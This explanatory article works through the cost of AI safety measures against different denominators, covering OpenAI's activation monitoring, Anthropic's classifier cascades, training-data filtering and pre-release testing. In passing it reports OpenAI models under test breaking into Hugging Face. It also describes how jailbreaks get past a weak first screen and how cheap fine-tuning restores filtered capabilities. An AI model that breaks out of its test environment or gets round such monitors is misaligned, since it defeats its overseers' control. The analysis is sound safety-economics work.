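# Which Unit of Accounting Should Judge Whether an AI Safety Measure Is Affordable

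## What a safety measure costs, and five ways to count it

AI developers take many steps to make their systems less likely to cause harm. They filter dangerous requests, remove hazardous material from training data, monitor a model while it works, or hold back a new model until testers have finished with it. All of these safety measures cost something, and disputes over whether a developer should adopt one, or a government should require it, often depend on whether the cost is affordable. People usually answer with a percentage. To choose its denominator, they must choose a unit of accounting, which is the thing they assign the cost to and compare it against. For AI, the main candidates are a query, a model, a deployment, a firm and a whole economy.

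A case from August 2026 shows how much the choice of unit matters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expanded its monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute, the processing work of AI chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring compute at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the part used to run a model and produce output. The 20% is an overhead, meaning extra compute as a percentage of what the system would use without the monitoring.

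The last two words of that quotation give the denominator. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) omits them. The article includes them, and adds that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors. Without that share, nobody outside the company can work out the overhead as a share of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used a fiftieth of that total, the overhead would be 0.4%, which a large company would barely notice. By contrast, a seller who added 20% to the price of a product with close competitors would be in serious trouble.

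OpenAI also reported substantial engineering work, a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and a hold on its largest planned run, none of which is included in the 20% overhead. The changes followed a security breach in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The overhead also excludes the compute OpenAI used to investigate the breach, which experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put at between $4m and $15m.

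### The units and the kinds of cost

A query is one request to a model and its answer, and the usual denominator is its price or the compute it uses. A model is the trained system, which may serve many products. The denominator can be what the model took to train or what it earns in a year, and the two often lead to different conclusions about whether a measure is affordable. A deployment is one use of a model in a particular product or organisation, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patient notes, and the natural denominator is the value of the contract. For a firm the denominator may be revenue, profit or total compute, and for an economy it is usually national income.

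The costs come in four kinds. A fixed cost, such as writing the monitoring software, is one the developer pays once, however many queries the model later answers. A running cost recurs with each query. Forgone revenue is the sales a firm loses because of a measure, for example when a filter rejects legitimate requests and the customers leave. A delay cost is whatever the firm would have earned or learned if the model had arrived sooner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of a race to build human-level AI, points out that ordinary economic models of research treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay. In a race, the lost speed may matter more than the money, because a rival can use the time.

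All four need a baseline of what would have happened without the measure, so that they count only the extra cost. If a bank would have insisted on a security test anyway, a law requiring the same test adds nothing to the cost of serving that bank. The full cost of the test is due to the law if no customer wanted it.

### Three questions inside "affordable"

"Affordable" may mean that the firm paying for a measure can bear the cost. Revenue is only a rough guide to whether it can. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the monitoring bill on to customers, and The Next Web notes that the company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. An unprofitable firm that absorbs such costs pays for safety out of investors' money, so what it can afford depends on their willingness to keep funding it as well as on its sales.

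A firm can easily afford a safety measure and still lose customers because of it. Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through a software interface can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. This way of counting compares a firm's cost with its rivals' costs, so a measure that every competitor must adopt may do no competitive damage. No such common rule existed in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.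 Industry insiders quoted by Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* doubted that the race between laboratories and countries could be reconciled with safety at all.

Expressing a measure's cost as a percentage of revenue or compute can't settle whether the harm avoided is worth that cost, because none of the denominators includes the harm. Much of the harm may also fall on people who neither make nor buy the model. A firm that would bear a tenth of the damage from an accident has a tenth of the financial reason to prevent it, so it may sensibly reject a measure that would be well worth the cost to everyone else.

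### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe one the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano distinguished two responses. Developers and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. The EA Forum's entry on the subject includes coordination among competitors to pay the tax together under the first response.

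LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since what is lost may be developers' time, compute or performance as well as money. Much of the early research measured performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers made smaller models somewhat worse at coding tasks and larger ones better. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also used "tax" for lost performance, but it compared the cost of the alignment work with the cost of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and called it modest. Leike's rough guess is that aligning the resulting system, InstructGPT, cost 5% to 20% of what its underlying model, GPT-3, cost to develop.

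Later papers use the phrase even more broadly. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training cut two models' reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the phrase as such a drop. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the side effects on a model's other values when training targets one of them. None of these can go into a budget until it is converted into money.

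Leike measures lost performance by how much extra compute the safer model needs to get back to the old standard. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but that figure includes the one answer the unprotected model would have produced anyway. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives a tax of 30%. The slip is small, and it is easy to make whenever someone counts the total instead of the increase.

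Leike also distinguishes performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes, which map fairly well onto the kinds of cost above. A development tax is mostly a fixed cost, and a time-to-deployment tax is a delay. A performance tax becomes a running cost if the firm buys compute to make up for the lost performance, or forgone revenue if the firm leaves the product worse and loses customers.

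Even for a single resource, the choice of budget to compare it with can determine whether safety's share is projected to rise or fall. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a specified resource that a specified method needs to bring a model from a specified starting point to a fixed safety target. If the burden grows as N^α, where N is the model's size, and the budget grows as N^β, the burden's share of the budget is proportional to N^(α−β). As models grow, this share rises if α is larger than β and falls if α is smaller. If α were 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a model ten times larger would have a burden about 32 times larger. If the budget is proportional to model size, it grows tenfold and safety's share roughly triples. But training compute grows faster than model size because developers also train larger models on more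 data. If the budget is training compute and grows as N², it grows a hundredfold and safety's share falls by about two-thirds.

### A worked example

In money, the cost of a measure over a given period is:

Total cost = fixed cost + (number of queries × running cost per query) + forgone revenue + cost of delay

Forgone revenue here means sales lost while the product is on the market, and delay covers what the firm loses before launch, so the two terms don't count the same sales twice.

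In this invented example, a safety measure costs $20m once plus $0.0002 per query. The model that uses it cost $400m to train and answers 100 billion queries a year at $0.01 each, so it brings in $1bn a year. The firm's total annual revenue is $50bn. If the measure drives away no customers and delays nothing, it costs $40m in the first year, made up of $20m in fixed costs and $20m in running costs.

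| Unit of accounting | Denominator | First-year cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Price of $0.01 | 2% for the running cost alone; 4% with the fixed cost spread over the year's queries |
| Model | Year's sales of $1bn | 4% |
| Model | Training cost of $400m | 10% |
| Firm | Revenue of $50bn | 0.08% |

An opponent of the measure would quote the 10% and a supporter the 0.08%, and both figures would be correct. Whether 4% of sales is a lot depends on the margin. If the model earns a profit of 3% on its sales, or $30m, the measure turns that into a loss of $10m but has little effect on the firm as a whole.

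The 10% figure divides a partly recurring cost by the training cost, which the firm paid only once. Over five years at the same volume, the measure costs $120m, which is 30% of the training cost but only 2.4% of five years' sales. Its share of the training cost has tripled, even though its share of sales has fallen.

Query volume matters just as much. For a model that cost the same to train but answers one billion queries a year, the measure's first-year cost falls to $20.2m. That is 5% of the training cost and 0.04% of the firm's revenue, so the measure looks cheaper than before on both counts. But it now costs about twice the model's sales, which are $10m.

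The two terms set to zero can also add up to more than the rest. If the larger model's safety measure blocks enough legitimate requests to lose 1% of its $1bn in annual sales ($10m) and delays the launch by two weeks (about $38m), the total rises from $40m to about $88m. More than half of that is lost sales rather than spending. This somewhat overstates the loss, since the firm saves the cost of answering the blocked requests, and some of the delayed customers will still buy later.

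Now suppose one customer pays the firm $10,000 a year, and a rule requires a $50,000 local audit of how that customer uses the model. The audit costs five times the contract, so a firm that looked only at that contract would decline it, yet $50,000 is just 0.0001% of the firm's revenue. Such audits remain a small share of revenue only while there are few such customers. If all of the model's $1bn in sales came from contracts of this size, there would be 100,000 of them, and auditing each would cost $5bn, or 10% of the firm's revenue. Adding customers reduces a model's fixed costs as a share of its revenue, but it doesn't reduce the share spent on per-deployment audits unless one audit can serve many customers.

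To measure the cost to the economy, suppose five such firms each adopt the original $40m measure, for a total of $200m. That is about 0.0007% of a national income of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace, an economy of this size adds $200m to its yearly output in under an hour and a half. Almost anything five companies do looks small on this scale. Some costs are also much smaller for the economy than for the firm. When a customer leaves a cautious firm for a careless one, the first firm loses revenue, but the economy loses little of it because the second firm gains the sale.

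The comparison with national income shows that the country can afford the measure, but not whether the measure is worth its cost. Even a small share of national income would be wasted on a measure that didn't reduce the risk. If the accident the measure guards against would do $10bn of damage, the $200m is worth spending when it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by at least two percentage points.

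## Filtering dangerous requests: the cost per query

A filter that checks every request does more work as traffic grows, so developers usually state its cost per query. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models or small add-ons that check requests to Claude and its answers for dangerous content, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version published in February 2025 needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone, slightly above the 20% that OpenAI reported for its monitoring. Its 2026 successor needs about 1% more.

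### How the classifiers work and what they cost

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but some users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. The classifiers provide a second check. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the company trains the classifiers on these. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the request and another read the answer. They cut the success rate of 10,000 test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

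Writing the constitution, training the classifiers and paying people to attack them are fixed costs. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 in prizes to the four people who beat the system in a public trial in February 2025, a small sum for a company of its size.

The running cost is much larger, because a separate classifier is a language model that has to read the whole text from the beginning. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, checking requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

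The classifiers also block some legitimate requests, which can reduce revenue. The 2025 system refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic than the unprotected model did. This was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype refused so many harmless requests and used so much compute that Anthropic doubted it would be practical to deploy.

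### How the overhead fell to about 1%

Anthropic's next design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. Some answers look harmless until the reader knows the question. Testers found serious failures less than half as often with the new classifier, but it used a larger model to read the answers and cost about 50% more than the earlier system.

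The researchers then added a first classifier that read every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that used three times as much compute. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this arrangement uses an average of 1/3 + (10% × 1), or about 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. Overall, compute fell to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's. The main reason was a newer model and better engineering, which had already cut the stronger classifier's compute by two-thirds, while screening cut the remainder by less than half.

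Most of the remaining compute went to the screen, so the next saving had to come from there. As Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds the results to get a danger score. This takes hardly any compute because the main model has already produced the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, or fragment of text. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

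The earlier study of reuse also tested retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. It gave illustrative overheads of about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe, because Anthropic keeps the true figures confidential. On prompts about biological weapons, the retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier with a 25% overhead. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier with a 2% overhead.

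In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the stronger classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. The system refuses 0.05% of queries, so the stronger classifier checks about 110 exchanges for each refusal. This is practical because a false alarm from the probe uses a little extra compute but doesn't annoy a customer. Nearly all the remaining compute overhead comes from the stronger classifier, so it would roughly double if the share of suspicious traffic doubled. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a lightweight filter first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology.

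Only someone who runs the model can use this method. A business that reaches Claude through an interface can't read its activations, and a developer that offers a model for download can't stop users from removing the probe.

### What the savings are measured against

Cunningham and colleagues describe the saving as 40-fold. Their cost table, which sets the earlier type of system at 100, shows how much that figure depends on the baseline.

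| System | Compute, earlier design = 100 | Final system's saving against it | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 29-fold | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43-fold | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then stronger one | 27.8 | 8-fold | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | – | 0.050% |

The "40x" compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving is still very large, about 29-fold, when compared with the design Anthropic had published a year earlier, but a third of the headline figure only reverses the cost that the exchange classifier had added.

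The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of Claude's. Multiplying it by the original 23.7% overhead gives about 0.8%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. However, that 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the month-long trial on live traffic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a cheaper line of models. The same separate classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so one that adds 1% to the cost of running one model would add 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run.

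The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations and the second is a share of individual queries. When the researchers rebuilt the earlier design and ran it on live traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the final system's 0.050% is a drop of about a third. The final system also refuses more than either of the two designs in between.

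Nothing in the results suggests that these savings made the final system weaker than the original. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the rebuilt earlier design and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system. A single failure is too few to show that the final system is safer than the two intermediate designs.

### The yearly bill for a firm

Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40bn a year at that pace. The overhead applies only to the part spent on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that part at $2.7bn and R&D compute, which is used to develop models, at $4.1bn, though it called its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. Serving customers was therefore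 about 40% of the 2025 total. The calculation below assumes that this share holds in 2026, which gives $16bn, and that the classifiers check all of that traffic.

| Unit and denominator | 23.7% overhead: $3.8bn a year | 1% overhead: $160m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Query sold for 1 cent | 0.06 cents | 0.002 cents |
| Firm: all compute, $40bn | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Firm: revenue at the third-quarter pace, $68bn | 5.6% | 0.24% |
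| Economy: US national income, about $30tn | 0.013% | 0.0005% |

Both systems cost a fraction of a cent per query, but the difference between them adds up to about $3.6bn a year. If a laboratory counts its classifiers as safety compute, an engineering success like this appears in its accounts as a large cut in safety spending.

The older system looks expensive but bearable compared with revenue, and much worse compared with profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026. Based on the compute figures in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, and the same 40% share, a 23.7% overhead would have cost about $530m that quarter, more than half the profit. A 1% overhead would have cost about $22m.

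The annual figures are rough because spending rose so quickly. Sacra gives $18.8bn for the first nine months of 2026, so if the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $29bn, not $40bn, and the two overheads would cost $2.7bn and $115m. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the third quarter's compute spending went on capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The third quarter is therefore a poor guide to a normal year, and a firm short of chips might have to run its classifiers on the most expensive compute it buys, or serve fewer customers.

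The same percentage overhead costs more in dollars when a firm spends more on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. With the same 40% share, a 23.7% overhead would cost OpenAI $4.7bn a year, and a 1% overhead would cost $200m.

### A tiny refusal rate and a large count

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Sacra reports that Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers. If each sent ten queries a day, a number chosen only for illustration, the system would refuse 200,000 queries a day, or 73 million a year. At a 0.38% rate, it would refuse about 555 million a year. The average customer would get about two refusals a year at the lower rate and about 14 at the higher one.

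At one cent each, 73 million refused queries would have brought in only $730,000. Losing a customer costs much more, since Anthropic's basic paid subscription is $240 a year. If one refusal in 100 led a subscriber to cancel, the loss would be about $175m a year, more than the $160m that the classifiers cost in compute. If one in 1,000 did, it would be $17.5m. So once the compute overhead has fallen to 1%, the refusals may well cost more than the compute. Some refusals are also correct, and a developer should count those as a benefit.

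Anthropic can partly choose its refusal rate. For most of the tests, the researchers adjusted the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A stricter setting would block more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones.

A refusal rate per query also doesn't show how refusals affect longer tasks. An AI agent that edits software or searches databases may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task. If each call had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a task with 500 calls would have a 22% chance of at least one refusal. At 0.38% per call, the chance would be 85%. In practice refusals cluster, so most tasks will have none and a few will have many. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If the overall refusal rate were 0.05% and every refusal fell on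 the 1% of traffic that concerned biology and chemistry, one in 20 of those queries would be refused. A laboratory might reasonably cancel its contract over that, even though the average for the whole service had not changed.

Closing whole accounts can cost far more than refusing single queries. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn. Much of this revenue may have nothing to do with weapons, but a company that closed all those accounts would lose many times what it spends on the classifiers.

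### Paying 100 times as much for a few actions

Anthropic's savings came from checking a small part of the traffic more carefully than the rest. Some people who work on AI safety think developers could take this much further. If catastrophic risk lies in a very small share of what AI systems do, a developer could use expensive precautions only there, such as having several independent models review each step. Spending 100 times the normal amount on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the total cost.

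The arithmetic is:

Overhead = cost of screening everything + share treated × (cost multiple − 1)

If screening used no compute and made no errors, the added compute would be 0.1% × 99, or 9.9%. Leike thought a penalty of 10% might already be prohibitive in a competitive market. But under the assumptions above, compute for serving customers is less than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a 10% increase in that compute would add about 2.4% to prices. The increase would come to $1.6bn a year, ten times the estimated bill for the present classifiers.

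The share in the formula has to be measured in compute rather than number of actions, because risky work may well be long and complicated. If the riskiest 0.1% of actions use ten times as much compute as the average action, they make up about 1% of total compute, and the overhead is about 99%.

The overhead also depends heavily on how accurately the developer can identify risky actions. Suppose a screen catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Because harmless actions are far more common, about 1.1% of all actions get the expensive treatment, and the overhead rises from 10% to 109%. Anthropic's probe flags 5.5% of traffic. If handling that traffic cost 100 times the normal amount, the total bill would be more than six times as high. Anthropic can afford to check flagged traffic again because the stronger classifier costs only a fraction of what the answer costs.

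The argument is much stronger with more than one round of screening. If a developer gave the expensive treatment only to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's full system now refuses, the treatment would add about 5% to the cost and the screening about 1%. Some of the customers the system now turns away would get an answer after a thorough check. This works for weapons because the danger is usually visible in the text of the exchange. But whether an agent should delete a database may depend on facts outside the conversation, and a screen that has to investigate them becomes expensive. A firm can sometimes avoid this problem by requiring agents to send every payment or change to a live system through one closely guarded channel, just as many companies let only a few employees make payments.

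A bad screen can also make the policy look cheaper than it is. One that misses half of the risky actions and raises no false alarms cuts the overhead from 10% to 5%, because the developer pays for half as many expensive checks. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that if an attacker can get the weaker model to classify a request as harmless, the request never reaches the stronger one. Developers can guard against this by flagging more traffic, but then they pay for more checks.

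Even with perfect screening, the added cost, which averages 10%, may fall very unevenly across customers. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, or 5% each on average. If all the risky actions came from one of them, they would make up about 2% of that customer's work, and the compute needed to serve it would roughly triple. Passing this cost on would raise the customer's price by nearly half. If the risky actions all came instead from a specialist laboratory with 0.2% of the traffic, half its work would need the expensive treatment. Its compute would cost about 50 times as much, and its bill would rise almost thirteenfold. Anthropic could spread the cost over all its customers, but then everyone else would pay for one laboratory's risks, and rivals without such a customer could undercut it.

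When the risk is this concentrated, checking the customer may be cheaper than checking the queries. Anthropic already does something like this with one of its most capable models. It offers the model as Fable 5.1 for general use and as Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. But vetting, like a local audit, can cost more than a small customer's contract is worth.

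## Removing hazardous training data: the cost per model

A developer can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from instead of checking every request. This filter runs only before training, so its cost is fixed and the model is the natural unit of accounting. However, mistakes are hard to correct. If the filter missed something important, the surest remedy is to train the model again, whereas a firm can replace a request filter while the model stays in service.

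### How a data filter works and what it costs

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for filtering training data and reports its costs. The large developers that filtered their data had not published either in any detail. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on a version without documents relevant to biological weapons.

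The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model drew from papers that experts had marked as relevant. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. This stage matters because the term search is crude. In one test, the search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

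O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the filter took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. About 70% of that went to building the filter, which a developer can reuse, and 30% to running it. The compute needed to run it depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. If a model ten times larger were trained on the same text, training would take ten times the compute, so the filter's percentage would fall to 0.08%.

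The 0.83% figure is based on arithmetic operations. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took 15,632. Filtering therefore used 18% as many chip-hours as training. The chips must have run far below full speed during filtering, perhaps because the word search runs on ordinary processors. The expert-marked papers came from a public research dataset called WMDP, which cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

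| What is counted | Amount | Share of training one model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to build and run the filter | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |
| Chip-hours to run the filter | 2,880 | 18% |
| Money to make the expert dataset | Over $200,000 | Over 300%, at $4 per chip-hour |

The dataset would add only 0.05% to the cost of a model that took $400m to train, and a developer that uses the existing dataset doesn't have to pay for it again. The research team didn't pay for the dataset either, and a cloud company donated chips for developing the filter, so the $476,000 contract for the team's pretraining includes little of the filter's cost.

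### What the filtered models lost

The team tested for hazardous knowledge using questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The two-stage filter lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice version from 43% to 35%. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the answers, accuracy fell from 36% to 26%, close to guessing.

The average of four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.4%, but most of the rise came from one reading test, and a broad test of knowledge fell by a point. These results show no clear general gain or loss from filtering.

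A developer can reduce the loss further by removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Removing words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology, which is close to medicine, but no worse at more distant subjects. If the same holds for weapons, the lost performance would mostly affect biologists, as refusals may.

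### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of baseline

In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is an existing model, Kimi K3, with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this later training, partly because of security material in general data and partly because of security exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

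Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the core of the Linux operating system. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gave K3 a similar score of 32%, though on a different test.

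The right baseline for measuring the effect of the cuts is the same model without them. Against that baseline, the cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled the share of tasks it failed. The released model still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts reduced that lead by only about a sixth.

Whether the release helped attackers also depends on what they could already download. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which the uncut version would have beaten and the released version did not. But even with the cuts, the release gave attackers something new. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on simulated computer networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach the level of that closed Anthropic model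 from June 2026.

Whether the 9.5-point drop counts against the measure depends on who would have used the lost capability. The measure is meant to make attackers less capable, but it also weakens defenders, since finding a flaw in one's own software takes much the same skill as finding one in somebody else's. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check old systems that get little attention.

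Moonshot bears a cost only if customers leave or pay less. The released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so most customers had little reason to leave. If security work brought in 2% of a model's $1bn in annual sales and a tenth of the security customers left, the developer would lose $2m in revenue every year, whereas the cost of filtering does not recur.

Measuring the loss can take more compute than removing the data, because the developer has to train a second version without the cuts. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered comparison model took about 120 times as much compute as their filter. Moonshot's second version probably took much less compute than a full training run, since it could start from Kimi K3, but Maier notes that the company gave no information about compute.

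### The break-even volume

A firm choosing between a measure with a fixed cost F and one with a running cost of r per query can compare them by volume. Over Q queries, the two cost the same when r × Q equals F, so:

Break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ running cost per query

The invented example in the first section had a fixed cost of $20m and a running cost of $0.0002 per query. If the first were the price of a data filter and the second the price of a rival request filter, the two would cost the same at 100 billion queries.

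| Queries over the model's life | Data filter | Request filter | Cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $20m, or 2 cents per query | $0.2m | Request filter |
| 100 billion | $20m, or 0.02 cents per query | $20m | Neither |
| 1 trillion | $20m, or 0.002 cents per query | $200m | Data filter |

The data filter costs 100 times as much as the request filter for the rarely used model, but a tenth as much for the popular one. A firm that looked only at the cost per model would prefer the request filter for the rarely used model and the data filter for the popular one. A firm that looked only at the price of a query, without estimating how many it would sell, couldn't rank the two filters.

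The break-even volume counts queries over the model's whole life. If a model answers 100 billion queries a year but the firm replaces it after six months, the request filter costs only $10m. Reusing the data filter makes data filtering cheaper for later models. If building the filter took 70% of the $20m, the same share as it took of O'Brien and colleagues' compute, cleaning new data for the next model would cost $6m and the break-even volume for that model would be 30 billion queries.

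Cheaper request filters also raise the number of queries needed for a data filter to break even. At 0.83% of a $400m training bill, a data filter would cost $3.3m. Using the earlier estimates for queries sold at one cent, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have cost that much after about 6 billion queries, and their 2026 successor would after about 140 billion. The firm also has to pay for the data filter before it knows whether anyone will use the model.

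The break-even comparison assumes that either measure would be enough on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still answer dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A request filter might catch that exchange, and a data filter would still help if someone got past the request filter. A firm that needs both should add their costs together instead of using the break-even volume to choose between them.

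### When the model runs on other people's computers

A developer that releases its model's weights cannot make other people run a request filter. A company that hosts the model may choose to add one, but an attacker with a private copy won't. In the table, a request filter is the better choice for a model that answers a billion queries, but the developer doesn't have that option for private copies. The developer also doesn't know how many queries those copies answer and earns nothing from them.

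Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro both through its own apps and as a download. It can check requests in its apps, but only removing the data also affects downloaded copies. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has another option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a database that contains it. This would give legitimate biologists back much of what filtering removed.

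For downloaded copies, the important figure is how much fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of text, an attacker needs to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable data could restore an ability removed by filtering for less than $100. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving out proteins from viruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

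The data may cost an attacker far more than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues point to the $200,000 spent on WMDP, which is only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. Data is a much smaller obstacle for the protein models, because databases of viral proteins are public. But undoing a filter is also a fixed cost, so one capable attacker can pay it once and share the altered model with everyone else. A filter that stops most people from retraining a model may therefore not stop them from using a retrained one. A developer should weigh the filter's cost against the harm one altered copy could do, which the cost per legitimate query does not measure.

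### Testing before release

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also mostly a fixed cost, and some prices are public. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of about $40,000 for nine models to make 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine sets of tests, or roughly $4,400 per model and less than $2 per attempt. An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs, or $190 per run, with each run covering a whole set of tests rather than a single task. These tests measure general ability, and a full safety assessment also needs specialists to design the tasks and interpret the results.

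On AISI's long tests, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 per attempt, running 200 tasks ten times each would cost $20,000.

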